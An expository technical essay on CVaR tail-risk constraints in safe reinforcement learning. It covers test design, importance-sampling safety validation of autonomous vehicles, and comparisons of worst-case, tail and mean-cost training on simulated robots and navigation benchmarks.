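When the tail is defined over scenarios, the tester has to estimate each scenario's average cost before ranking them, and errors in these averages bias the estimated CVaR upward. A scenario can rank in the worst tenth because its true average cost is high or because its test runs happened to have high costs. In the second case, the CVaR estimate includes an inflated average.

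In the earlier example where an episode in any scenario costs 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, the true scenario-level CVaR is 10. With many scenarios, this is the estimate at α = 0.1:

| Runs per scenario | Estimated scenario-level CVaR |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 28 |
| 100 | 15.5 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 |

With one run per scenario, the test measures the episode-level tail instead of the scenario-level tail, which overstates the tail risk. More runs per scenario reduce the overstatement but leave fewer scenarios for the same total number of runs, and a test with few scenarios may miss the rare bad ones.

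The best split between scenarios and runs per scenario depends on how noisy single episodes are. Suppose the scenarios' true averages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, and episodes within a scenario have a standard deviation of 20. With m scenarios and r runs in each, the overstatement is about 70/r and the sampling error about 9.6/√m. For 10,000 episodes, the expected squared error is smallest with roughly 100 scenarios and 100 runs in each, which gives an overstatement of 0.7 and a sampling error of 1.0. With eight times as many episodes, the best split has four times as many scenarios and twice as many runs in each.

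A designer who needs a guarantee should use more scenarios and fewer runs of each. The sample size in the DKW bound is the number of scenarios, because repeated runs of one scenario give no information about the others. With 100 scenarios, ε is again 0.122 and the bound equals the maximum, however many runs each scenario gets. The noisy averages overstate the CVaR, but the guarantee still holds because a bound on their CVaR also holds for the smaller true value.

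A useful check is to pick the worst tenth of scenarios from one set of runs and average their costs over a second set. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the second, so the overstatement disappears. The result may be slightly too low, because the scenarios picked may not be the worst ones, but together with the original estimate it gives a rough range. If there are few enough scenarios, the designer can run all of them, as Karimi and colleagues did for one of their tasks. The only noise left is then the variation between runs of the same scenario.

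Having few repeats is also a problem for pass-or-fail tests. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system, on 14 driving skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. They ran each test case three times and counted any collision as a failure. A case with a 20% chance of collision would pass such a test about half the time. The system had no collisions in 36 cut-in cases, or 108 runs. Even if those runs were independent random draws, that result would be consistent with a collision rate of up to 2.7%.

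Their companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), claims more confidence than this by assuming that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass similar cases. In the cut-in example, they assign zero probability to a hidden failure near a passed case, which is a strong assumption for software that can fail abruptly.

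### Why test scenarios must be fresh

The bounds also assume that the test episodes played no part in producing the policy. An agent may have learned to handle the scenarios it trained on, so its cost on them can be lower than on new draws from P. Its cost can also be lower on scenarios that the designer used to choose among policies or to fix a fault.

Choosing among agents by their test results can make those results misleading, even when every test uses new scenarios. Suppose a designer retrains an agent five times, and each version is as dangerous as the fast policy. Each has a 37% chance of passing a 100-episode test, so there is a 90% chance that at least one passes. If the designer deploys that version and reports its test result, the result is very little evidence that the agent meets the constraint.

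The remedy is to run one final test on the chosen policy or to correct for the number of candidates. With K candidates, replacing δ by δ/K keeps the chance of wrongly passing any of them below δ. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) includes this correction in its CVaR bound. In the example with no observed costs, testing 20 candidates requires only about 2,400 episodes instead of 1,200, and the candidates can all share the same episodes.

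### Accelerated testing

Crashes can be so rare that even 240,000 episodes would probably contain none. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated a vehicle that crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million tests, each a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. Estimating that rate to within 30% at 90% confidence requires about 30 crashes, or 190 million tests in natural traffic.

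Feng and colleagues reduced this number with importance sampling. The other cars normally drive as people do in recorded traffic. At critical moments, one of them may attempt a dangerous manoeuvre, with a probability set by a neural network, and each crash counts according to its importance weight. They trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible, because most moments in traffic are harmless and only add noise to the training.

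The vehicle crashed in 0.32% of these tests, about 20,000 times its rate in natural traffic, and the weighted crash rate agreed with the natural one. The method needed 91,000 tests on average, 2,100 times fewer than testing in natural traffic needed for the same precision. Those tests would contain about 290 crashes, but because the crashes had unequal weights, they provided only as much information as 30 crashes in natural traffic.

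The reduction in testing was larger for a real car on test tracks with simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues needed 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic.

If crashes are the only cost and occur in at most a fraction α of episodes, the CVaR equals the mean cost divided by α, so a 30% error in the mean is also a 30% error in the CVaR.

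In 2026, Liu and colleagues applied a later version of this approach to Autoware.Universe. From about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test track, which took 936 hours, they estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. Learned samplers have also helped just to find failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used two on a commercial self-driving truck system and found failures that ordinary random testing had not.

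### Failures that the sampler misses

Importance weights can't make up for a kind of failure the sampler never produces, however many other crashes it causes. When Feng and colleagues trained a sampler on tests it had generated itself, it caused more crashes as training went on, but the resulting estimate of the natural crash rate was too low. They avoided this by generating the training tests with a fixed sampler.

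Suppose the sampler never produces a type of crash that accounts for half of all natural crashes. The estimate then converges to half the true rate, with a narrow confidence interval. Checking that the weights average about 1 won't reveal the error, because the missing episodes have a total probability below one in 10 million under P.

Samplers often miss failures because they rely on a stand-in for the agent. Liu and colleagues, for example, use a model of human drivers to predict which manoeuvres are dangerous, so situations that a person would handle easily get no extra tests, even if the software fails in them. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reduce this mismatch by updating the stand-in with results from the agent under test. They also draw some scenarios from the natural distribution,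 which guarantees that testing will eventually reach every failure.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. If a fifth of 91,000 tests came from natural traffic, a crash type that occurs 0.8 times in 10 million tests would have about a one in 700 chance of appearing in those 18,200 tests. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because the few test series that include such a crash would greatly overestimate the rate.

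The confidence bound of Dietrich and colleagues accounts for this risk. Its error term grows with the largest possible weight, which is 5 when a fifth of the tests are natural. In their cruise-control example, the sampler had learned where failures occur, and the bound approached the true failure rate much faster than a binomial bound. But if no failures appear, it takes about 17,000 tests to show that the failure rate is below 0.25%, compared with 1,200 in natural traffic. Oversampling is therefore much better for measuring known kinds of failure than for showing that there are no others.

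Testing whole journeys can reveal some of the others. In the laps run by Liu and colleagues, the car sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout after steering around a vehicle that was entering. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so testing a few similar cases could miss the fault. The developers fixed it after receiving the report.

In that test, Liu and colleagues gave the software the exact positions of all other vehicles instead of simulating its cameras and sensors. Their estimated crash rate therefore excludes crashes that would happen because the software failed to detect something, and running more laps would not change that.

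## Does a tail constraint avoid the over-caution of worst-case training?

In the vehicle example with a budget of 5, a worst-case constraint selects the slow policy, which earns a reward of 4, while a CVaR constraint at α = 0.1 selects the measured policy, which earns 9. But that example has only three policies with known costs. A real agent has to learn its policy, and experimental results so far are mixed. On some simulated robots, agents kept the tail cost within budget and lost little reward. On others, stricter constraints eliminated nearly all the reward, and the tail cost still exceeded the budget.

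### The case against minimax training

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) formalizes the worst-case problem. The designer specifies a set of possible transition models without assigning them probabilities. Among the policies that meet every cost budget under every model in the set, the agent looks for the one with the highest worst-case reward. The model that is worst for reward can differ from the one that is worst for cost. For example, a vehicle might earn the least reward in heavy traffic and do the most harm on an empty, icy road. The formulation evaluates its policy using the reward from the first and the cost from the second, although no single trip has both conditions.

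A single unavoidable failure makes a worst-case budget impossible to meet, as with the unsolvable attacks in driving simulators. The same can happen even when every failure is avoidable. Suppose a vehicle approaches a blind bend on a two-lane road. In 2% of scenarios an obstacle blocks the left lane beyond the bend, in another 2% an obstacle blocks the right lane, and hitting one costs 20. A driver who knew which lane was blocked would never hit anything, but the agent doesn't know, so its worst-case cost is 20 whichever lane it picks. Picking a lane at random lowers the average cost in each bad scenario only to 10, so no policy meets a worst-case budget of 5. Always keeping left does meet a CVaR budget of 5 at α = 0.1, because its CVaR is 0.02 × 20/0.1 = 4.

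The other main objection to worst-case training is that a very improbable scenario can determine how the agent behaves everywhere. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* against an earlier method that adapts the policy to the worst case even if that case almost never happens. In the vehicle example, suppose the extreme scenario occurs once in a million trips instead of once in a hundred, and ordinary trips make up the difference. The worst-case constraint still selects the slow policy and gives up 60% of the reward. The fast policy's CVaR falls from 6.7 to 2.7, so it now satisfies the CVaR constraint.

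Queeney and Benosman also object to worst-case training on practical grounds, because it has to keep searching for the worst environment as the policy changes. Most implementations approximate this search with many simulated environments or with a second network that learns to interfere with the agent. That interference can be dangerous if the training data come from a physical robot.

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that CVaR training, like worst-case training, amounts to training against an adversary, but a weaker one, because its disturbance budget has to last the whole episode. The agent's caution therefore depends on how much disturbance the adversary is allowed, and a worst-case method with a modest adversary can be less cautious than a CVaR method with a very small α.

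### A car that stays 585 metres behind

A driving experiment in *ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021) shows how extreme the caution can get. An agent following another car on a highway had first learned by imitation to keep a headway of about 2 seconds, the time needed to cover the gap to the car in front. An adversary then took control of the front car and tried to cause collisions. Kuutti and colleagues limited that car's speed, braking and acceleration so that every collision was avoidable.

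The adversary's reward was the inverse of the headway, and the agent aimed to keep that reward low. Some versions added a distillation term, which penalises the agent for acting differently from the original imitation policy in the same state. The versions also differed in whether the adversary kept learning and how many adversaries there were. The last column below gives the average number of collisions while a new adversary trained against the finished agent for 2,500 episodes.

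| Agent | Mean headway, ordinary traffic | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Collisions, new adversaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 |
| Fixed adversary, no distillation | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed adversary, distillation | 3.30 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| One learning adversary, distillation | 2.02 s | 0 | 1,150 |
| 25 learning adversaries, distillation | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 |

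Without distillation, the agent never crashed, but it stayed an average of 585 metres behind the other car, so it had more or less stopped following it.

This is weaker evidence against worst-case training than it looks. The objective of the agent trained without distillation didn't reward keeping up with traffic, and falling back is the easiest way to lower an adversary's reward for closeness. The agent trained with distillation against 25 adversaries drove normally and had 90% fewer collisions than the imitation policy. So training against an adversary doesn't have to make an agent overly cautious if the objective also rewards ordinary performance. A constrained agent with a separate reward already has such a term, whether its constraint is on the tail or on the worst case.

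The distillation term wasn't enough by itself, though. An agent trained with it against a fixed adversary learned to beat only that adversary, and crashed in ordinary traffic and in nearly every episode against new ones.

### When the worst case is the right one to plan for

A tail constraint depends on a reference distribution P, but an attacker chooses scenarios deliberately. If an event has a probability of one in 10,000 under P and an attacker can cause it at will, its density ratio is 10,000. Covering that ratio would require an α of 0.0001, at which the CVaR is close to the maximum cost. A worst-case constraint is simpler and doesn't require guessing how the attacker will behave.

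Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, built a constraint of this kind for attackers who tamper with what the agent observes. The attacker can shift each observation a small distance from the true state and can build up the disturbance over successive steps. For each state, the method computes which actions the policy might take if an attacker shifted its observation. A critic then assumes that the agent takes the costliest of these actions at every future step:

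worst cost(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ × E[ max over a′ of worst cost(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on future costs, and a′ ranges over the actions the attacker could induce. The budget applies to this worst cost, so training doesn't need an actual attacker. Two other constraints make the agent's rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a car had to move around a circle or along a track without leaving the safe area. They compared it with the same learning algorithm without any defence.

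| Task | Reward without attack, undefended | Reward without attack, TCRL | Cost under attack, undefended | Cost under attack, TCRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball, circle | 808 | 669 | 75.4 | 3.8 |
| Ball, track | 1,132 | 1,032 | 241.5 | 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 175 | 161 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Car, track | 814 | 760 | 30.8 | 0.2 |

The defence reduced the reward by 7% to 17% when nobody was attacking, a modest loss for protection against an attacker who can raise the cost to 75 or 240. The loss is probably this small because the attacker can only slightly change the observations, so the agent can handle even the worst case.

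A simpler attack, designed only to raise the cost, did more damage to TCRL on all four tasks than the attack in the table, which Xu and colleagues designed as a worst case. The simpler attack produced a cost of 15.6 for the ball on the circle. On every task, an agent trained against it withstood it better than TCRL did. TCRL also earned more reward under the worst-case attack than without it, even though that attack was meant to lower reward. The method clearly helps against deliberate attackers, but its measured costs are not upper bounds.

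Worst-case problems also have a computational advantage over CVaR, which doesn't break down into steps. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* explains that standard step-by-step algorithms still find the best policy if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities separately in each state. But this assumption is very pessimistic, as in the earlier example where the adversary made all ten junctions go wrong.

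### Early comparisons on simulated robots

The two most direct comparisons are early, from 2016 and 2019. Neither has a safety cost separate from the reward, so they show how tail training affects performance but not how it works with a limit on harm.

In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. Its body mass, joint inertia, joint damping and ground friction varied between scenarios. In each round, the method ran one episode in each of 240 scenarios and updated the policy using only the worst-performing fraction α of those episodes. The first 100 of 200 rounds used all the episodes (α = 1), because starting with a small α made learning unstable. They then tested the policies on a grid of physical conditions.

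| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One average robot | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| All scenarios, α = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| α = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| α = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 reduced the mean return by 5% and more than doubled the 10th-percentile return. A return of about 2,500 means the robot kept hopping to the end without falling. The policy trained with α = 0.1 reached this in at least 90% of conditions, while the policy trained with α = 1, which weights all scenarios equally, fell short in more than a quarter. Training on a single average robot gave by far the worst results.

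Reducing α further to 0.05 lowered the mean by another 6% and barely changed the 5th percentile. That could be the beginning of over-caution or just noise, since each update then used only 12 episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues didn't include a strict worst-case method. Their results show that optimizing the tail can sacrifice little mean performance compared with optimizing the average, but not that it beats minimax training.

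Hiraoka and colleagues trained agents to learn options, which are reusable sequences of actions such as walking or jumping. Their method minimises the average loss while capping the CVaR of the loss (α = 0.1), where the loss is the negative of the reward. They compared it with methods that minimise only the average loss, only the worst-case loss, or only the loss in the worst tenth of episodes. They tested the methods on three simulated robots, each with two distributions of physical conditions, using 36 training runs per method.

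The cap was the best CVaR that any of the other three methods had reached, so it was a demanding target. The constrained agents met it in 213 of 216 runs. They also earned more on average across all conditions than the worst-case and tail-only agents in all six settings, and they did better in the tail than the agents trained on the average.

One of the robots had to hop past a block of ice. The ground usually had good grip but was very slippery one time in ten. The agent trained for average performance leaned far forward, which helped it jump over the block in normal conditions but made it fall on slippery ground. The constrained agent stayed upright. It hopped onto the block and slid across in normal conditions, and stopped in front of the block on slippery ground. It gave up on the task only in the rare scenario, as it should under a tail constraint.

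The comparison was somewhat unfair to worst-case training, because the worst-case agent prepared for friction or mass to take whichever value was worst at each step, while in the tests these properties stayed fixed for a whole episode. An agent trained for the worst single scenario might have been less cautious.

Unlike tail-only training, a constraint lets the agent go back to improving its average return once its tail return is good enough. An agent that optimises only the tail gains nothing from doing well in other scenarios, which may be why RoML raised the tail return in all 18 comparisons but the mean return in only 5.

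Training on the average alone sacrifices safety. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023), agents trained for the best average over many simulated environments earned 14% more reward than agents trained in one environment. But they met their safety constraints in only 76% of test cases, a smaller share than agents trained against an adversary.

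### Navigation, where stricter constraints failed

The most thorough test of tail constraints with a separate safety cost is also the least encouraging. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) used the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push an object, and each step that breaks a safety rule adds to the cost. Tetteh and Fleming ran every trained agent for 100 episodes on newly generated layouts and averaged the ten highest episode costs.

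They began with five standard algorithms that constrain the mean cost, on three of the navigation tasks. These are some of the results:

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR as a multiple of the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal, level 1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| Goal, level 1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| Goal, level 1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
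| Goal, level 2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| Button, level 1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |

In all nine combinations tested, the CVaR was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Despite the paper's title, eight of the nine also exceeded the budget on the mean. In those eight, the algorithms failed to meet their own constraint, which is a different problem from meeting a mean constraint and still having a bad tail. The exception is CPO, which met the budget with a mean of 19 but had a CVaR of 139. A later result on a pushing task clearly shows the same pattern, with SAC-Lagrangian having a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76.

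Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraints, in 38 training runs on the level 1 goal and button tasks:

- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** A critic predicts whether the agent can still avoid a violation. In one version, the agent pursues reward only where the critic says it can.
- **Budget as state (4 runs).** The agent observes how much of its budget is left, and once it has overspent, a penalty replaces the reward.
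- **Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs).** The Lagrange multiplier λ responds to the tail of recent episode costs instead of their mean.
- **Quantile critic (9 runs).** A critic predicts the distribution of future cost in each state, and the agent pays a penalty for the average of its upper tail.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost became stronger, the return fell towards zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130 on the goal task and between 200 and 420 on the button task, so no agent came close to a tail cost of 25.

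These agents earned almost no reward but still had very high-cost episodes, so their low reward does not look like over-caution. On a task with stationary hazards, a robot that never moved would also earn almost nothing, but it would incur no cost unless it started in a hazard. A policy within the tail budget therefore probably exists on the goal task, though training did not find even the motionless one. The experiment does not show whether any policy can stay within the budget and still earn substantial reward.

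Some of the failure may come from the implementations. The tail-driven multiplier λ used the worst 10% of the last ten training episodes, which is a single episode, so it followed a very noisy signal. Runs were also short. Even a million steps are only about a thousand full-length episodes, with about a hundred in the worst tenth. Each of the 38 configurations was run once, and only 16 went through the standard 100-episode test.

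Other tail methods have done better on navigation. Lee and colleagues report that theirs was the only PPO-based method with zero violations on their four navigation tasks. Tangri and Calliess found that their method, Canary, was the only one to meet its constraint reliably during training in every environment they tested, including a navigation task with hazards. These studies used different settings, so their results can't be compared directly with those of Tetteh and Fleming, but they make it unlikely that tail methods fail on navigation in general.

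### Running, where many methods succeeded

Tetteh and Fleming also tested four tasks in which a simulated robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. Each step above the limit adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is again 25. Here they used OQ-SAC, their adaptation of ORAC, which combines optimistic exploration with a penalty on predicted tail cost. They fixed the multiplier by hand for each task.

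OQ-SAC met the tail budget in every run on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, it met the budget in four of five runs, and the other run had a CVaR of 28.3. Its agents didn't have to stop moving to meet the budget. The cheetah and hopper tasks are the most informative because standard SAC-Lagrangian had its worst tails there.

| Method | Cheetah, return | Cheetah, CVaR | Hopper, return | Hopper, CVaR |
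| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC-Lagrangian, mean budget of 25 | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC, penalty on mean cost instead | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| OQ-SAC without optimistic exploration | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, lower mean budget | 1,693 | within 25 | 1,000 | within 25 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, lower mean budget | none found | none found | 1,319 | 0 |
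| WCSAC | 2,756 | 0 | 1,016 | 180 |

OQ-SAC brought the cheetah's tail cost down from 597 to 0 with about 12% less return. But the version that penalised the mean cost did the same, and its average return was slightly higher on the cheetah and much higher on the hopper. The cheetah comparison isn't quite even, since the full method trained for half as long, but all the OQ-SAC versions trained for the same length of time on the hopper.

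Tetteh and Fleming also tried lowering the mean budget to 10 and 5, which kept the CVaR within 25 in three of four cases. Neither budget guarantees this, since that would take a mean of at most αd = 2.5. On the cheetah, the agent that succeeded earned 41% less return than OQ-SAC. For PPO-Lagrangian on the cheetah, no budget they tried was low enough, partly because an agent can exceed the budget it is given. Each of these results comes from a single run.

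WCSAC, which constrains an estimate of the CVaR itself, failed badly on the hopper. But Tetteh and Fleming gave it a fixed multiplier of 5 on every task, compared with 20 to 30 for OQ-SAC, so this result isn't strong evidence against it.

### Why running was easier

Tetteh and Fleming argue that an agent can control its tail risk only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. To check this, they ran selected OQ-SAC agents for 200 episodes each. On the cheetah task, all episodes were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On the level 2 goal task, the safe episodes had almost no return. On the button task, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

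Part of this is true by definition. Every agent that meets the tail budget has at least 90% safe episodes, and if its average return is high, most of that return normally comes from the safe episodes. Finding safe, high-return episodes in successful agents but not in unsuccessful ones therefore does little to explain why the successful agents succeed.

Their data on cost distributions come closer to an explanation. One SAC-Lagrangian agent on the cheetah task had separate groups of low-cost and very high-cost episodes. That agent already had a low-cost way of running, and training only had to make it more common. On the button task, a similar agent's costs were spread out, with no obvious group of good episodes to reinforce. These are only one agent of each kind, but further experiments could test the explanation on agents early in training, before anyone knows which ones will succeed.

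They also varied the number of hazards on the level 1 goal task, keeping everything else the same:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

More hazards generally meant a worse tail, but even the agent with one hazard was over budget. A high share of safe episodes doesn't rule out a bad tail. With two hazards, only 6% of episodes were over budget, but their average cost must have been at least 177 to produce a CVaR of 116.

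With eight hazards, the safe episodes earned slightly more reward than the average episode. Safety and reward evidently did not conflict in those episodes, perhaps because the layout left a clear path. If so, the layout largely determines which episodes fall in the tail, and it would help to rank layouts by their average cost, as a scenario-level constraint does. Tetteh and Fleming ranked only single episodes.

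They acknowledge that task type and outcome are confounded. Every running task had at least one method that controlled the tail, and no navigation task did. The two types differ in more than the frequency of good episodes. A runner's cost depends only on its own speed, while a navigating robot faces a different arrangement of hazards each time. Most results also rest on three training runs, and each CVaR is based on ten episodes.

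### Is CVaR itself needed?

CVaR or something like it is hard to replace as a measurement, because the mean doesn't show how bad the worst episodes are. On the pushing task, the mean cost is 8, well within the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes has an average cost of 76.

The case for CVaR as a training constraint is weaker. In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, on every task where penalising the tail succeeded, at least one attempt to penalise the mean did too. This makes sense on the running tasks because a robot can run well without ever breaking the speed limit, so a strong enough penalty on the mean can push the cost to nearly zero. CVaR is never more than the mean divided by α, so pushing the mean that low also forces CVaR down.

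A mean constraint might also suit the pushing task, for a different reason. The CVaR of 76 is about 9.5 times the mean of 8, close to the largest possible ratio of 10, so nearly all the cost falls in the worst tenth of episodes. A mean budget of 2.5 and a CVaR budget of 25 are therefore almost the same constraint on this task, and it is hard to find a policy that meets either one.

CVaR becomes necessary when a safe policy has small, regular costs and a dangerous one has rare, large costs. For example, in the guarded maze used to test ORAC, if the guard is present 10% of the time, the short path has a mean cost of 3.8, which is lower than the long path's constant cost of 4. Every mean budget that allows the long path therefore also allows the short one. A CVaR budget of 5 at α = 0.05 allows only the long path, which has a CVaR of 4, compared with 20 for the short path.

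That maze is small, and its designers built it to make this point. Real tasks could easily have the same structure. For example, a cautious driver might brake often and mildly annoy passengers, while a bold one might rarely brake but occasionally hit someone. Nobody has yet shown a CVaR constraint beating a well-tuned mean constraint on a large task of this kind.

Until someone does, a designer can reasonably start with a lower mean budget, which needs no special software, and measure the CVaR on fresh episodes. If the tail is still over budget, or if the lower budget reduces reward too much because of routine small costs, the designer can then switch to a CVaR constraint.
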